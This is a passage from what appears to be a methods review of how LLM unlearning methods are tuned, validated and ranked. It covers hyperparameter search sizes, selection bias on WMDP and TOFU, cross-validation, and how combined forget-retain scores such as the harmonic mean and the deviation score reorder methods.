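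Where the search ranges lie matters more. GradDiff's five learning rates differ by a factor of at most 5, while UNDIAL's three differ by a factor of 30. One of SimNPO's settings takes only the values 3.5 and 4.5, whereas RMU's steering coefficient runs from 1 to 100. A narrow range is efficient if it surrounds a good value, but choosing one requires knowing roughly where that value lies. Earlier researchers may have learned this from trials that are not counted in the 27.

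The choice of retain weight may have put GradDiff and RMU at a disadvantage. GradDiff's grid stops at 10, while *Composable Interventions for Language Models* needed at least 40 on another benchmark. Dorna and colleagues list no retain weights for RMU, and their formula adds the forget and retain losses, whereas Li and colleagues gave the retain loss hundreds of times more weight. RMU lost more general ability than any other method in the TOFU comparison, and a heavier retain weight might have prevented some of that loss. Good weights can differ between benchmarks and models, so only a wider search could show whether heavier weights would have helped.

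None of the listed grids varies the number of training steps either, although stopping early greatly improved KL. Methods given the same number of trials can also use different amounts of computing time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, an NPO run took about twice as long as a GradDiff run. If each trial includes a full evaluation, the computing time for 27 GradDiff trials would be enough for only 15 NPO trials.

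### The two SCRUB results

The first version of the WMDP paper compared CUT, the forerunner of RMU, with three baselines. Li and colleagues list 36 hyperparameter combinations each for SSD and for LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. For SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on forget data and match them on retain data, they list 18, plus a shorter schedule at the highest learning rate. Trying every combination in CUT's grid would take 750 trials, but varying one setting at a time would take only about 40. They do not say which approach they used, so CUT's search could have been about the same size as the baselines' or more than 20 times larger.

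They also plotted the results of the hyperparameter search. The baselines either failed to lower WMDP accuracy much or lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU. The plots are better evidence for CUT than a single row per method, because they show that the baselines didn't fail because of one unlucky choice of hyperparameters. They don't rule out better settings outside the searched ranges. The right range for each method is hard to know in advance, and the ranges searched differed so much that LLMU's lowest learning rate was ten times SCRUB's highest.

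SCRUB's results are harder to interpret because the first version of the paper gives two different sets of scores. Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 on MT-Bench, the conversation test, before unlearning.

| Result | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, first version, main table | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| SCRUB, first version, detailed table | 43.4 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 1.43 |
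| SCRUB, later version, main table | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| CUT, first version, both tables | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

The MT-Bench score is still 1.43 in the later version of the paper. The WMDP questions had changed by then, so small differences in accuracy from the first version mean little. It is unclear from the scores why the first version had two rows.

CUT beats SCRUB on all four measures whichever row is right. But if the SCRUB model scored 7.09 on MT-Bench, it could still hold a normal conversation, and it would have been reasonable to try stronger unlearning settings. If it scored 1.43, it barely functioned, which would suggest that the settings were already far too destructive. More tuning might not have helped in either case. Li and colleagues note that SCRUB does poorly when most of the relevant training data are unavailable, as they were here.

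### Plotting the best result against the number of trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best result after each number of tuning trials. Readers could then compare two methods at the same number of trials, even if the researchers ran more for one of them.

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ random configurations of a method and sorts their scores from best to worst, $v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_N$. The expected best score from $k$ of those trials is

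$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} v_i\,\frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ trials in which $v_i$ is the best score. Each unlearning trial has two scores, so the researcher also needs a rule for what counts as best. One option is to set a retain budget, the largest acceptable loss of general ability. Any configuration whose loss exceeds this budget gets the original model's forget score, since the researcher could use that model instead.

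For example, take a model that scores 64 percent in biology. Method A lowers this to 28 percent with a tenth of its configurations, method B lowers it to 32 percent with half of them, and all other configurations have no effect. The expected best scores would be:

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| 20 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| 27 | 30.1 | 32.0 |

Method B is the better choice for a developer who can run only five trials, but method A becomes better at 21. Reporting only the best of 27 trials would hide how hard it is to find good settings for method A. Because settings transfer poorly, anyone applying method A to a new model would probably have to repeat much of that search.

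The curve still depends on the search ranges, so researchers need to fix and publish them before drawing configurations at random. It does not apply to searches in which each trial builds on the last, and it does not remove selection bias if researchers rank the trials by test score.

The main burden is running enough trials for every baseline. Yang and colleagues report GPU time for tuning on WMDP with Zephyr-7B that works out to about 1.1 hours per GradDiff trial and 1.3 per NPO trial, including evaluation. At those rates, 27 trials would take about 30 GPU-hours for GradDiff and 34 for NPO. Running three seeds per configuration would triple both figures.

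Curves for TOFU could take much less compute, because Dorna and colleagues released the unlearned models from their study. Rescoring all 199 configurations in their grids would require no new unlearning runs and would take about nine GPU-hours, at the speed of Yang and colleagues' full evaluations of a model of the same size.

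## Held-out validation and when the forget set may be used for tuning

Tuning every method thoroughly makes a comparison fairer, but it also gives researchers more scores to choose from. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, explains why tuning is still necessary. It trained two methods, KL Min and RMU, under identical settings and scored both on held-out examples. The shared settings supported opposite conclusions about which method was better, so the paper calls for tuning each method separately. Researchers need a separate set of questions for this, because examples used for tuning are no longer held out.

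### Three positions on tuning with the test questions

Dorna and colleagues call repeated tuning against the forget set of TOFU or MUSE "a permissible approach". Researchers normally keep test data out of tuning so they can measure how a model performs on unseen data. They argue that the aim in TOFU and MUSE is to erase a known set of data. A developer would naturally check the model against that set before deployment and adjust the settings if anything remained.

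Li and colleagues want to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using limited samples of it, so a method must also remove facts that are not in those samples. They therefore assume that an unlearning method has no access to the WMDP questions, and they contrast this with unlearning for copyright or privacy. But their biology forget text includes papers that the question writers used, so it overlaps with the questions in content, though not in wording. Their account of the hyperparameter search mentions no validation questions, so the settings may have been chosen using the WMDP questions themselves.

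Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks without held-out questions encourage researchers to fit their methods to the available questions. Some effective solutions are filters that inspect prompts or outputs, and designing one for a benchmark involves looking at its questions. If the benchmark also doesn't specify the data to forget, the test questions become the only definition of the task.

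These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Tuning on the questions is harmless if they are the target itself, but not if they are only a sample of it.

### Target or sample

When the questions in the forget set are everything the model must unlearn, the forget score is a complete count and has no sampling error. Suppose a company must stop its model from giving 400 particular answers. It tries 50 configurations and keeps the model that gives the fewest, 12. The figure is accurate for that model, but it is a biased estimate of how well the method works, because another run with the same settings would probably give more than 12.

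When the questions are a sample of a field, as in WMDP, choosing the lowest of 50 scores introduces selection bias, so the published score tends to overstate how much of the field the model has forgotten.

TOFU is harder to classify than Dorna and colleagues' argument implies. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that replaces the output with a refusal if the question or response contains the full name of a forgotten author. The filter caught every forget question on the two smaller tasks and 99.7 percent on the largest, and it blocked no retain questions. The one question-answer pair it missed contained only the author's last name.

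This filter is a nearly perfect solution if the target is only the 400 question-and-answer pairs. But a person who asks for deletion wants the facts gone however someone asks about them, and the model behind the filter still retains them all. TOFU's questions are the whole target if the claim is that a model no longer gives these answers to these questions, but only a sample of the possible ways to ask if the claim is that the facts have been removed from the model.

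The argument for tuning on the forget set also doesn't extend to the retain set. Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so retain questions are nearly always a sample. Researchers therefore need separate retain questions for tuning, even when they have a complete list of what the model must forget.

Dorna and colleagues also advise against tuning on "oracle" metrics, which need a retain model or fresh data from the same source as the forget set. A developer who needs unlearning would rarely have either. They therefore tuned on measures of memorisation and utility, and used their privacy measures, which compare each model with a retain model, only in the final evaluation.

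This keeps the privacy scores free of selection bias, but a search without a retain model cannot detect excessive forgetting. On their memorisation score, where higher means that less knowledge remains, the retain model set the ideal at 0.31, but the GradDiff model that the search selected scored far higher, at 0.97. A developer might avoid this by first fine-tuning the model on some invented authors, building a retain model for that small task, and using it to find settings that stop the forgetting at the right point. Those settings might not transfer to the real data, but the developer could first test whether they transfer to a second group of invented authors.

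Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question which metrics to use for tuning and whether they must differ from the reported ones.

### Four designs for validation

Researchers who need separate data for tuning can get them in several ways, which protect against different errors.

| Design | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the questions | Luck on particular questions | Reliance on wording, topics or sources that both parts share |
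| Split by topic or source document | Luck, and forgetting limited to the topics used for tuning | Reliance on a shared question format |
| Tuning on a cheap substitute metric and reporting a better one | Forgetting that appears only on the cheap metric | Luck on questions that both metrics use, and good settings that the cheap metric ranked low |
| Separate private questions | Luck, and any narrow fit that the new questions can expose | Reliance on anything the private and public questions share |

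*Revisiting the Past* (2025), which proposes unlearning with a record of the model's earlier states, split the TOFU evaluation data at random, using 15 percent to choose hyperparameters by a geometric mean of several metrics and 85 percent for testing. The same split of the forget questions alone would leave 60 of 400 for tuning on the largest task and only 6 of 40 on the smallest. A small validation set does not bias the reported score, but it makes the choice of settings less reliable. A random split also puts questions about the same author in both sets, so a model that has forgotten that author will do equally badly on both.

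*LLM unbranding* (2026), which makes models forget commercial brands, built a new validation set for each brand and used it to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs. Each set has 40 forget prompts. Half follow the format of the training prompts, and the others include requests for recommendations, questions about slogans and scenario descriptions. Another 100 general instructions and 20 questions about world facts test what the model should keep. This variety protects against overfitting better than a random split of identically worded questions would. But the set deliberately mirrors the final evaluation, so it can't reveal overfitting to the prompt types they share. It is also small, so a single answer moves the world-facts score by five points.

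WMDP would allow a split by topic. Li and colleagues sort its biology questions into six categories, including viral vector research (228 questions) and expanding access to pathogens (135). A researcher could tune on three categories and report results on the other three. The comparison should also use each category's score before unlearning, because some topics are harder.

A stricter version would also exclude the papers that the test categories are based on from the forget text. If accuracy on those categories then stayed high, the method would have removed only what the text covered. This would directly test Li and colleagues' aim of removing a whole field from limited samples, which splitting only the questions can't do.

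Researchers could also tune on a different subject. Li and colleagues released three other unlearning tasks, in which the model must forget the economics, law or physics questions in MMLU and keep the rest. If researchers chose settings on economics and applied them unchanged to biology, they could not have picked those settings for happening to score well on WMDP. The settings might work badly on biology, though, and the result would then reflect how well settings transfer more than how well the method can perform.

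### Tuning on a cheap substitute

Some evaluations cost too much to run on every configuration. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) propose ATWU, a method that learns which words in a text carry the information to be forgotten. They use a language model to grade answers to paraphrased questions, some of which are preceded by examples from the retain set. The grader agreed with human labels on about 96 percent of a sample of 440 answers. One full evaluation cost about $180, so grading all 55 trials in their TOFU search would have cost about $9,900 for each method.

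They tuned on extraction strength instead. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $k^*$ be the smallest number of opening tokens that a researcher must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}$$

A model that recites the whole answer from the question alone has an extraction strength of 1. On TOFU, the search maximised average extraction strength on the retain questions minus the average on the forget questions. It ran 50 trials per method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then five more to adjust the learning rate for a model eight times larger. The grader evaluated only the selected models.

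This substitute is weak because it requires an exact match. Yüce and colleagues point out that a model that reproduces every token of an answer except the last scores 0, the same as a model that retains nothing of the answer. The table compares their substitute with the grader's score for the four methods that did best on the substitute. The grader's score is the percentage reduction in forget performance minus the percentage loss in retain performance.

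| Method | Extraction-strength gap, used for tuning | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |

The four methods score almost the same on the substitute, but ATWU's score from the grader is more than twice FUNDIAL's. Yüce and colleagues take this as a reason to rely on the grader, and it is a good argument against reporting extraction strength alone. It also casts some doubt on the comparison, because only one FUNDIAL configuration was graded. FUNDIAL may be a weak method, or tuning on the substitute may have selected poor settings for it. Grading each method's top three configurations would help to distinguish these explanations and would cost $540 instead of $180.

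A substitute metric removes only part of the selection bias if it uses the same questions as the reported metric. With $K$ equally good configurations and independent errors, choosing by the substitute shrinks the bias from the earlier $s\,m_K$ to

$$q\,s\,m_K$$

where $q$ is the correlation between a configuration's errors on the two metrics. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the bias remains. If the two metrics use separate random samples of questions, $q$ is close to zero and so is the bias.

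The search also involved a manual choice. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, Yüce and colleagues rejected the top-scoring trial for SatImp because the model had forgotten too little, and used the second-best. They disclose this exception, and it was probably sensible, but it shows that the substitute could give a high score to a model for keeping knowledge rather than losing it.

With their longer search, RMU came third of nine methods on the larger Llama model, scoring 85.9 against 91.7 for ATWU, the best. RMU had done poorly on TOFU in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and this suggests that poor settings explain at least some of its weak results on that benchmark.

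In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether textbook chapters written by a language model could replace the expert-chosen forget text for WMDP. For each combination of model, method and forget text, they ran a grid search and scored every configuration on WMDP, on tests of mathematics and trivia, and on tinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU and the only substitute among these benchmarks. They then ran the three best configurations on the full MMLU and reported averages over the three.

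The full MMLU score is almost free of selection bias, because tinyMMLU makes up a very small part of the exam. The WMDP score is subject to this bias, since Zhu and colleagues report accuracy on the same questions they used to choose configurations. Averaging three configurations would reduce the bias on WMDP biology only from 2.9 to 2.5 points, assuming 50 equally good configurations with independent errors. They could have treated forgetting like retention by screening on a quarter of the WMDP questions and reporting accuracy on the rest, which would have widened the interval by about 15 percent.

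Their main comparisons probably don't depend on this. With RMU on Mistral-7B, the expert text and the synthetic textbook both gave a biology score of 30.9 percent, and both scores went through the same selection. On Llama-3 8B, the expert text gave 27.8 percent and the textbook gave 49.2 percent, a gap far too large to come from selection noise.

### How much fitting the evidence shows

The most extreme known case of fitting to WMDP is ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts). ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a classifier to recognise prompts about the forgotten subject, then distorts those prompts before the model processes them to make the answers worse. In the first version of the ECO paper, which Thaker and colleagues examined, the WMDP classifier was trained on the benchmark's questions rather than on the unlearning texts.

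The standard testing software begins every question with a fixed phrase that names the topic. Topic names in the retain questions generally contained the word "college", and those in the hazardous questions did not, so the classifier could sort the prompts perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 percent, which is below chance.

The 37 percent is the classifier's accuracy at sorting prompts, not a WMDP score. ECO's developers also trained the classifier on the test questions, which allows far more fitting than choosing a learning rate does, so the collapse does not indicate how much bias ordinary tuning causes. The collapse does show the main weakness of a random split. Both halves would have contained the phrase, so the classifier would have looked perfect on the held-out half too.

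Thaker and colleagues then trained a simpler classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. They report scores for the held-out half and for all the questions together. If the halves are equal in size, readers can calculate the score on the training half from these two scores.

| Test | No unlearning | All questions | Held-out half | Training half (inferred) |
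|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Accuracy was slightly higher on the training half in all three WMDP subjects. It would have been lower if the classifier had merely memorised the hazardous questions. The halves are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but in biology the data rule out an advantage of more than about 3 points from fitting.

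The MMLU scores do show signs of fitting. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the held-out half than on the half used for tuning, about four times the standard error of the difference. The classifier probably mistook more of the unfamiliar ordinary questions for hazardous ones. The measured loss of general ability was 2.4 points on all questions but 4.0 on the held-out half. Researchers who hold back only forget questions would miss this kind of damage.

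These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary tuning, because a trained classifier has much more freedom to fit the questions than a search over 50 configurations. They don't cover other formats, since both halves consist of multiple-choice questions. When Thaker and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on WMDP's unlearning texts, it did no better than chance on the questions. They attribute this to the difference between scraped articles and exam questions. If they are right, a classifier trained on exam questions might fail just as badly on ordinary requests.

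RMU lowered accuracy about as much on Li and colleagues' 122 private biology questions as on the public ones. Since the private questions cover more dangerous material, this is some evidence that RMU's effect extends beyond the exact content of the public set.

Comparing the public and private scores gives much weaker evidence about tuning. Choosing the best of 50 configurations would make the public score too low by at most about 3 points, while a score on 122 questions has a margin of about 8 points either way. Detecting a 5-point gap between the two scores 80 percent of the time would take about 1,400 private questions. No number of private questions would be enough to detect a 3-point gap that reliably, because the public score is too noisy.

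A private set that nobody used for tuning still gives an unbiased estimate of performance on questions of that kind, even when the estimate is too imprecise to reveal a small bias in the public score. This depends on researchers keeping the test data out of training and tuning. Thaker and colleagues found two unlearning papers that claimed success on another benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, after training and testing on the same data, although the benchmark supplies a held-out test set.

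### What a split costs

Setting aside half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions for tuning widens the confidence interval by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 40 percent. At an accuracy of 30 percent, the margin grows from ±2.5 to ±3.6 points. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much selection bias it removes, which depends on how similar the configurations' errors are.

The table gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, for the best-scoring of 50 equally good configurations. The correlation is between any two configurations' errors.

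| Correlation | Tune and report on all 1,273 questions | Tune on half, report the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.75 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.9 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |

When configurations are closely related, splitting the questions can make the reported score less accurate on average. This is the best argument against routinely splitting a benchmark of this size in half. But the error from a split is as likely to make a method look worse as better, and an ordinary confidence interval accounts for it, whereas selection bias always makes the method look better and isn't included in that interval.

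An uneven split loses less precision in the reported result. Keeping 85 percent of the questions for the report widens the interval by 8 percent and leaves 191 for tuning. If two configurations truly differ by 5 points, choosing between them on 191 questions would select the worse one about one time in seven if their errors are independent, and about one time in 60 if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. That is accurate enough to find a good configuration, though not necessarily the best.

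Small subsets can't bear any split. WMDP's 20 reconnaissance questions already say very little, and so do the 40 questions on TOFU's smallest task.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids most of this cost by letting every question serve both purposes at different times. For WMDP biology it would work as follows:

1. Run every configuration once and record its answers to all 1,273 questions.
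2. Divide the questions at random into five groups of about 255.
3. Set one group aside, choose the best configuration using the other four, and record that configuration's score on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this for each group and average the five scores.

All 1,273 questions count toward the result, but none is used to choose the configuration it is used to evaluate. RMU needs no extra unlearning runs for this procedure, because it trains on separate text and the answers already exist. A method that trains on the test questions, as EvoMU does on WMDP, would need a new run for each group of questions, with that group left out of training.

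If one configuration is clearly the best, it is selected every time, and the cross-validated score equals its ordinary score. If several are nearly tied, the choice will vary between groups, and the cross-validated score will usually be higher than the lowest ordinary score. The gap between these two scores is a rough estimate of how much of the apparent forgetting was luck.

The averaged score describes the whole procedure of searching and choosing, and may not be the score of any single model. That suits a paper that recommends a method, but a developer who needs a figure for one set of weights would do better to test those weights on fresh questions. The confidence interval is only approximate because the five choices rely on overlapping questions.

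Cross-validation also requires a selection rule that a program can repeat. If the rule limits the loss of general ability, that loss should be measured on retain questions split into separate groups in the same way. Cross-validation would not correct for a researcher adjusting the grid after seeing all the results, or overruling the top trial by hand. Questions from the same source should go into the same group. WMDP's six biology categories would make natural groups, and leaving out one category at a time would show whether settings chosen on five topics also work on the sixth.

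Splitting the existing questions into validation and test sets cannot reveal overfitting to their format, because both sets share it. Thaker and colleagues recommend held-out questions in formats that researchers have not seen, such as short answers alongside multiple choice. A set of short-answer questions could be fairly small, because a model can rarely guess a short answer. If an unlearned model got none of 100 short-answer questions right, the 95 percent upper bound on its true accuracy would be about 3 percent. A guessing-level score on 100 four-choice questions is consistent with the model knowing up to about 10 percent of the answers.

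## Combining forgetting and retention in one number

If one configuration forgets more than another but also does more damage, neither is better until someone decides how much damage the extra forgetting is worth. Researchers often settle this with a combined score, a single number computed from the forget and retain scores. Whether or not they realize it, their choice of formula determines how much damage they accept in exchange for more forgetting.

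### Five formulas and their exchange rates

Let $F$ be the forget score and $R$ the retain score, each between 0 and 1. Most combined scores treat $F=0$ and $R=1$ as the perfect result. The simplest is the difference $R-F$, which Yüce and colleagues used to tune their models.

Zhu and colleagues chose and reported configurations by a weighted percentage change,

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on MMLU, a test of school mathematics and a trivia test.

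Dorna and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, because a high value requires good results on both sides:

$$H = \frac{2(1-F)R}{(1-F)+R}$$

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the deviation score, $100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$, which Yang and colleagues later used to select models. It measures the distance from the perfect result, $F=0$ and $R=1$, so lower is better. For their overall results, Yang and colleagues instead used the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, roughly $\sqrt{((1-F)^2+R^2)/2}$.

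Each formula implies an exchange rate: the number of points of retained ability a model can lose for one more point of forgetting without changing its combined score $S$. In symbols, it is

$$-\frac{\partial S/\partial F}{\partial S/\partial R}$$

In the table, $F_0$ and $R_0$ are the scores before unlearning.

| Combined score | Exchange rate | At $F=0.4$, $R=0.9$ | At $F=0.1$, $R=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
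| Difference | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted percentage change | $R_0/F_0$ | Same everywhere | Same everywhere |
| Harmonic mean | $(R/(1-F))^2$ | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| Deviation score | $F/(1-R)$ | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Root mean square | $(1-F)/R$ | 0.67 | 1.29 |

Shen and colleagues justify the deviation score by the "equal importance" of forgetting and retention. The formula is symmetric, but the loss of retention that offsets a given gain in forgetting still differs by a factor of 12 between the two models in the table. Under both the deviation score and the harmonic mean, improving the weaker side counts for more. Under the root mean square, improving the stronger side counts for more, so a model with perfect retention and no forgetting gets 0.71, slightly more than a model with 0.70 on both.

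With the weighted percentage change, the trade-off between forgetting and retention depends on the model's scores before unlearning, not on how dangerous each subject is. Zhu and colleagues' Mistral-7B model started at 67.5 percent on WMDP biology, 41.5 on WMDP cybersecurity and 59.6 on MMLU. Because MMLU is one of three retain tests, a one-point drop in biology offsets a 2.6-point drop in MMLU, while a one-point drop in cybersecurity offsets a 4.3-point drop.

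*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports the distance to the perfect result, both on the original scale and after rescaling each score by its minimum and maximum. If the minimum and maximum come from the methods being compared, adding one very bad method changes how much forgetting counts relative to retention, which can reorder the other methods. The paper also gives confidence intervals for the forget and retain scores and marks the models that no other model beats on both, so readers don't have to rely on the distance alone.

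### Different models with the same score

Take a model that starts with $F=1$ and $R=1$. The table gives four of the combined scores for five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | $F$ | $R$ | Difference | Percentage change | Harmonic mean | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Forgot everything, lost half its ability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.67 | 50 |
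| Forgot half, otherwise intact | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.67 | 50 |
| Forgot three quarters, lost a quarter | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.75 | 35 |

None of the four scores separates the third outcome from the fourth. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept the third and reject the fourth, while a company removing a few outdated facts from a popular assistant would do the opposite.

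Similar cases occur in real results. Zhu and colleagues used Representation Rerouting to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B, with forget texts from different sources.

| Forget text | WMDP biology | MMLU | School mathematics | College biology | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.0 | 63.8 | 75.3 | 74.3 | – |
| Filtered from web text | 26.8 | 42.7 | 60.7 | 29.4 | 22.9 |
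| Synthetic textbook | 37.7 | 58.1 | 75.9 | 73.4 | 21.4 |

Using the filtered text gave the higher combined score, although the model lost 21 points on MMLU and nearly all its advantage over guessing in college biology. Using the textbook left much more hazardous knowledge in place but did little damage. Which model is better depends on its use, and the gap of 1.5 in the combined score doesn't help in choosing between them.

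A combined score also ignores anything that isn't in the formula. Yüce and colleagues' final score subtracts the retain loss from the forget reduction. On TOFU, a method called JensUn scored 88.3 and RMU scored 85.9. But when a judge compared each method's answers with the original model's, JensUn won 11 percent of the time and RMU won 50.5 percent. JensUn's text had also become far more repetitive. Yüce and colleagues call RMU the runner-up to their own method despite its lower score, presumably for this reason. They also set negative differences to zero, so on RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, a baseline that reduced forget performance by 12.3 percent and retain performance by 17.0 percent received the same score as the unmodified model.

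The root mean square has a similar problem with weak results. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Yang and colleagues' overall score was 5.57 before unlearning and 5.64 after GradDiff. A separate score from a language-model judge, based on criteria including fluency and relevance, fell from 6.25 to 0.05. The overall score therefore barely changed even though the model's answers to the forget questions had apparently become useless.

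### A competition that needed a floor

In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe an unlearning competition with more than 100 submissions. They ranked the entries by the plain average of three numbers: a harmonic mean of 12 forget and retain scores, a privacy score, and MMLU accuracy. They expected that this average could favour models badly damaged by unlearning, so for the 7-billion-parameter model they also required MMLU accuracy of at least 0.371, which was 75 percent of the original model's accuracy.

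| Team | Forget and retain tasks | Privacy | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 had the higher average, but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU score was close to random guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports the drop as 46 percent and takes it as a sign that larger models need fewer update steps.

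The three numbers have equal weights but different ranges. MMLU could fall only from 0.494 to about 0.25, the guessing level, so destroying all the knowledge it measures would lower an entry's average by only 0.08. The privacy score could range from 0 to 1, so it could change the average by 0.33. Even the MMLU floor of 0.371 was lenient, because a model at that score has lost half its advantage over guessing. Ramakrishna and colleagues observed that most entries finished above the floor, and suspect that teams tuned their methods to stop before crossing it.

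The privacy score contains another ambiguity. It comes from a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a given text. If $A$ is the attack's success measure, with 0.5 for guessing, the score is

$$1 - 2\,|A-0.5|$$

The second-placed team scored 0.048. That could mean $A=0.976$, where clear traces of the forgotten texts remain in the model, or $A=0.024$, where the model assigns those texts unusually low probability because it has forgotten too much. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest incomplete removal, but excess forgetting seems at least as plausible, since the same entry scored 0.98 or higher on every forget task.

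### Two rankings of the same TOFU models

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight tuned models on TOFU twice, first by the harmonic mean of memorisation, privacy and utility, and then without privacy. A high memorisation score means little of the knowledge targeted for forgetting remains. The privacy score measures how closely the model's results under membership inference attacks match those of the retain model. Utility is measured relative to the model before unlearning.

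| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.40 (7th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.76 (2nd) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.14 (8th) |
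| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7th) | 0.71 (3rd) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

Changing the ranking method moves GradDiff from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, even though the models are the same. Dorna and colleagues point out how much the choice matters and don't claim to know which method is right.

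Neither ranking reflects much of a balance between the scores. The methods rank exactly by memorisation score when privacy is excluded, and by privacy score, apart from ties, when it is included. Utility varied too little between models to change either ranking.

The harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the smallest, so a model with a privacy score of 0.06 can't have a combined score above 0.18, however good its other scores are. The harmonic mean also magnifies small errors in the weakest number. If AltPO's privacy score were 0.08 instead of 0.06, its combined score would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, and it would be the only method in fourth place.

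### When the ideal model gets a poor score

Dorna and colleagues give the retain model, TOFU's ideal result, memorisation 0.31, privacy 1.00 and utility 0.99. Their second table lists its combined score as 0.58, but that is the value with privacy included. The harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.31 \times 0.99}{0.31 + 0.99} \approx 0.47$$

Six of the eight methods score higher than this. SimNPO exceeds it by only 0.02, which may be noise, but GradDiff's 0.87 is far above the ideal. A model can beat the retain model on this score only by showing less knowledge of the authors than a model never trained on them, so the score rewards excess forgetting.

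The deviation score does the same. Shen and colleagues' own method, LUNAR, changes the activations on forget questions so that the model says it can't answer. They tested it on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts, and measured ROUGE-1, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. A retain model scored 0.341 on the forget questions, presumably because its made-up answers often share some words or digits with the right ones.

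We can measure the distance from this model instead of from zero. If $F^*$ is the retain model's forget score, the adjusted formula is

$$100\sqrt{(F-F^*)^2+(1-R)^2}$$

The table applies it to the Llama-2-7B results. DPO here trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Method | Forget | Retain | Deviation score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 | 0 |
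| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 39.8 | 12.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.866 | 52.4 | 21.3 |
| KL | 0.517 | 0.833 | 54.3 | 24.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.541 | 0.908 | 54.9 | 22.0 |

Under the adjusted score, LUNAR drops from first to last and NPO rises to first. The adjusted score is crude, since the outputs of two models can have the same number of words in common with the correct answers even when the models behave differently. But Shen and colleagues describe the ideal as a model indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain data, and their own score ranks the model trained only on that data below both LUNAR and DPO.

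They also have a reason for wanting more than this ideal, since a retain model makes up answers about the missing contracts and users can reintroduce the removed facts in a prompt. LUNAR's near-zero forget score is a success for a product that should refuse such questions, but the original deviation score is the wrong measure for a deletion request where the goal is to match a model that never saw the data.

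### How the score decides which model gets reported

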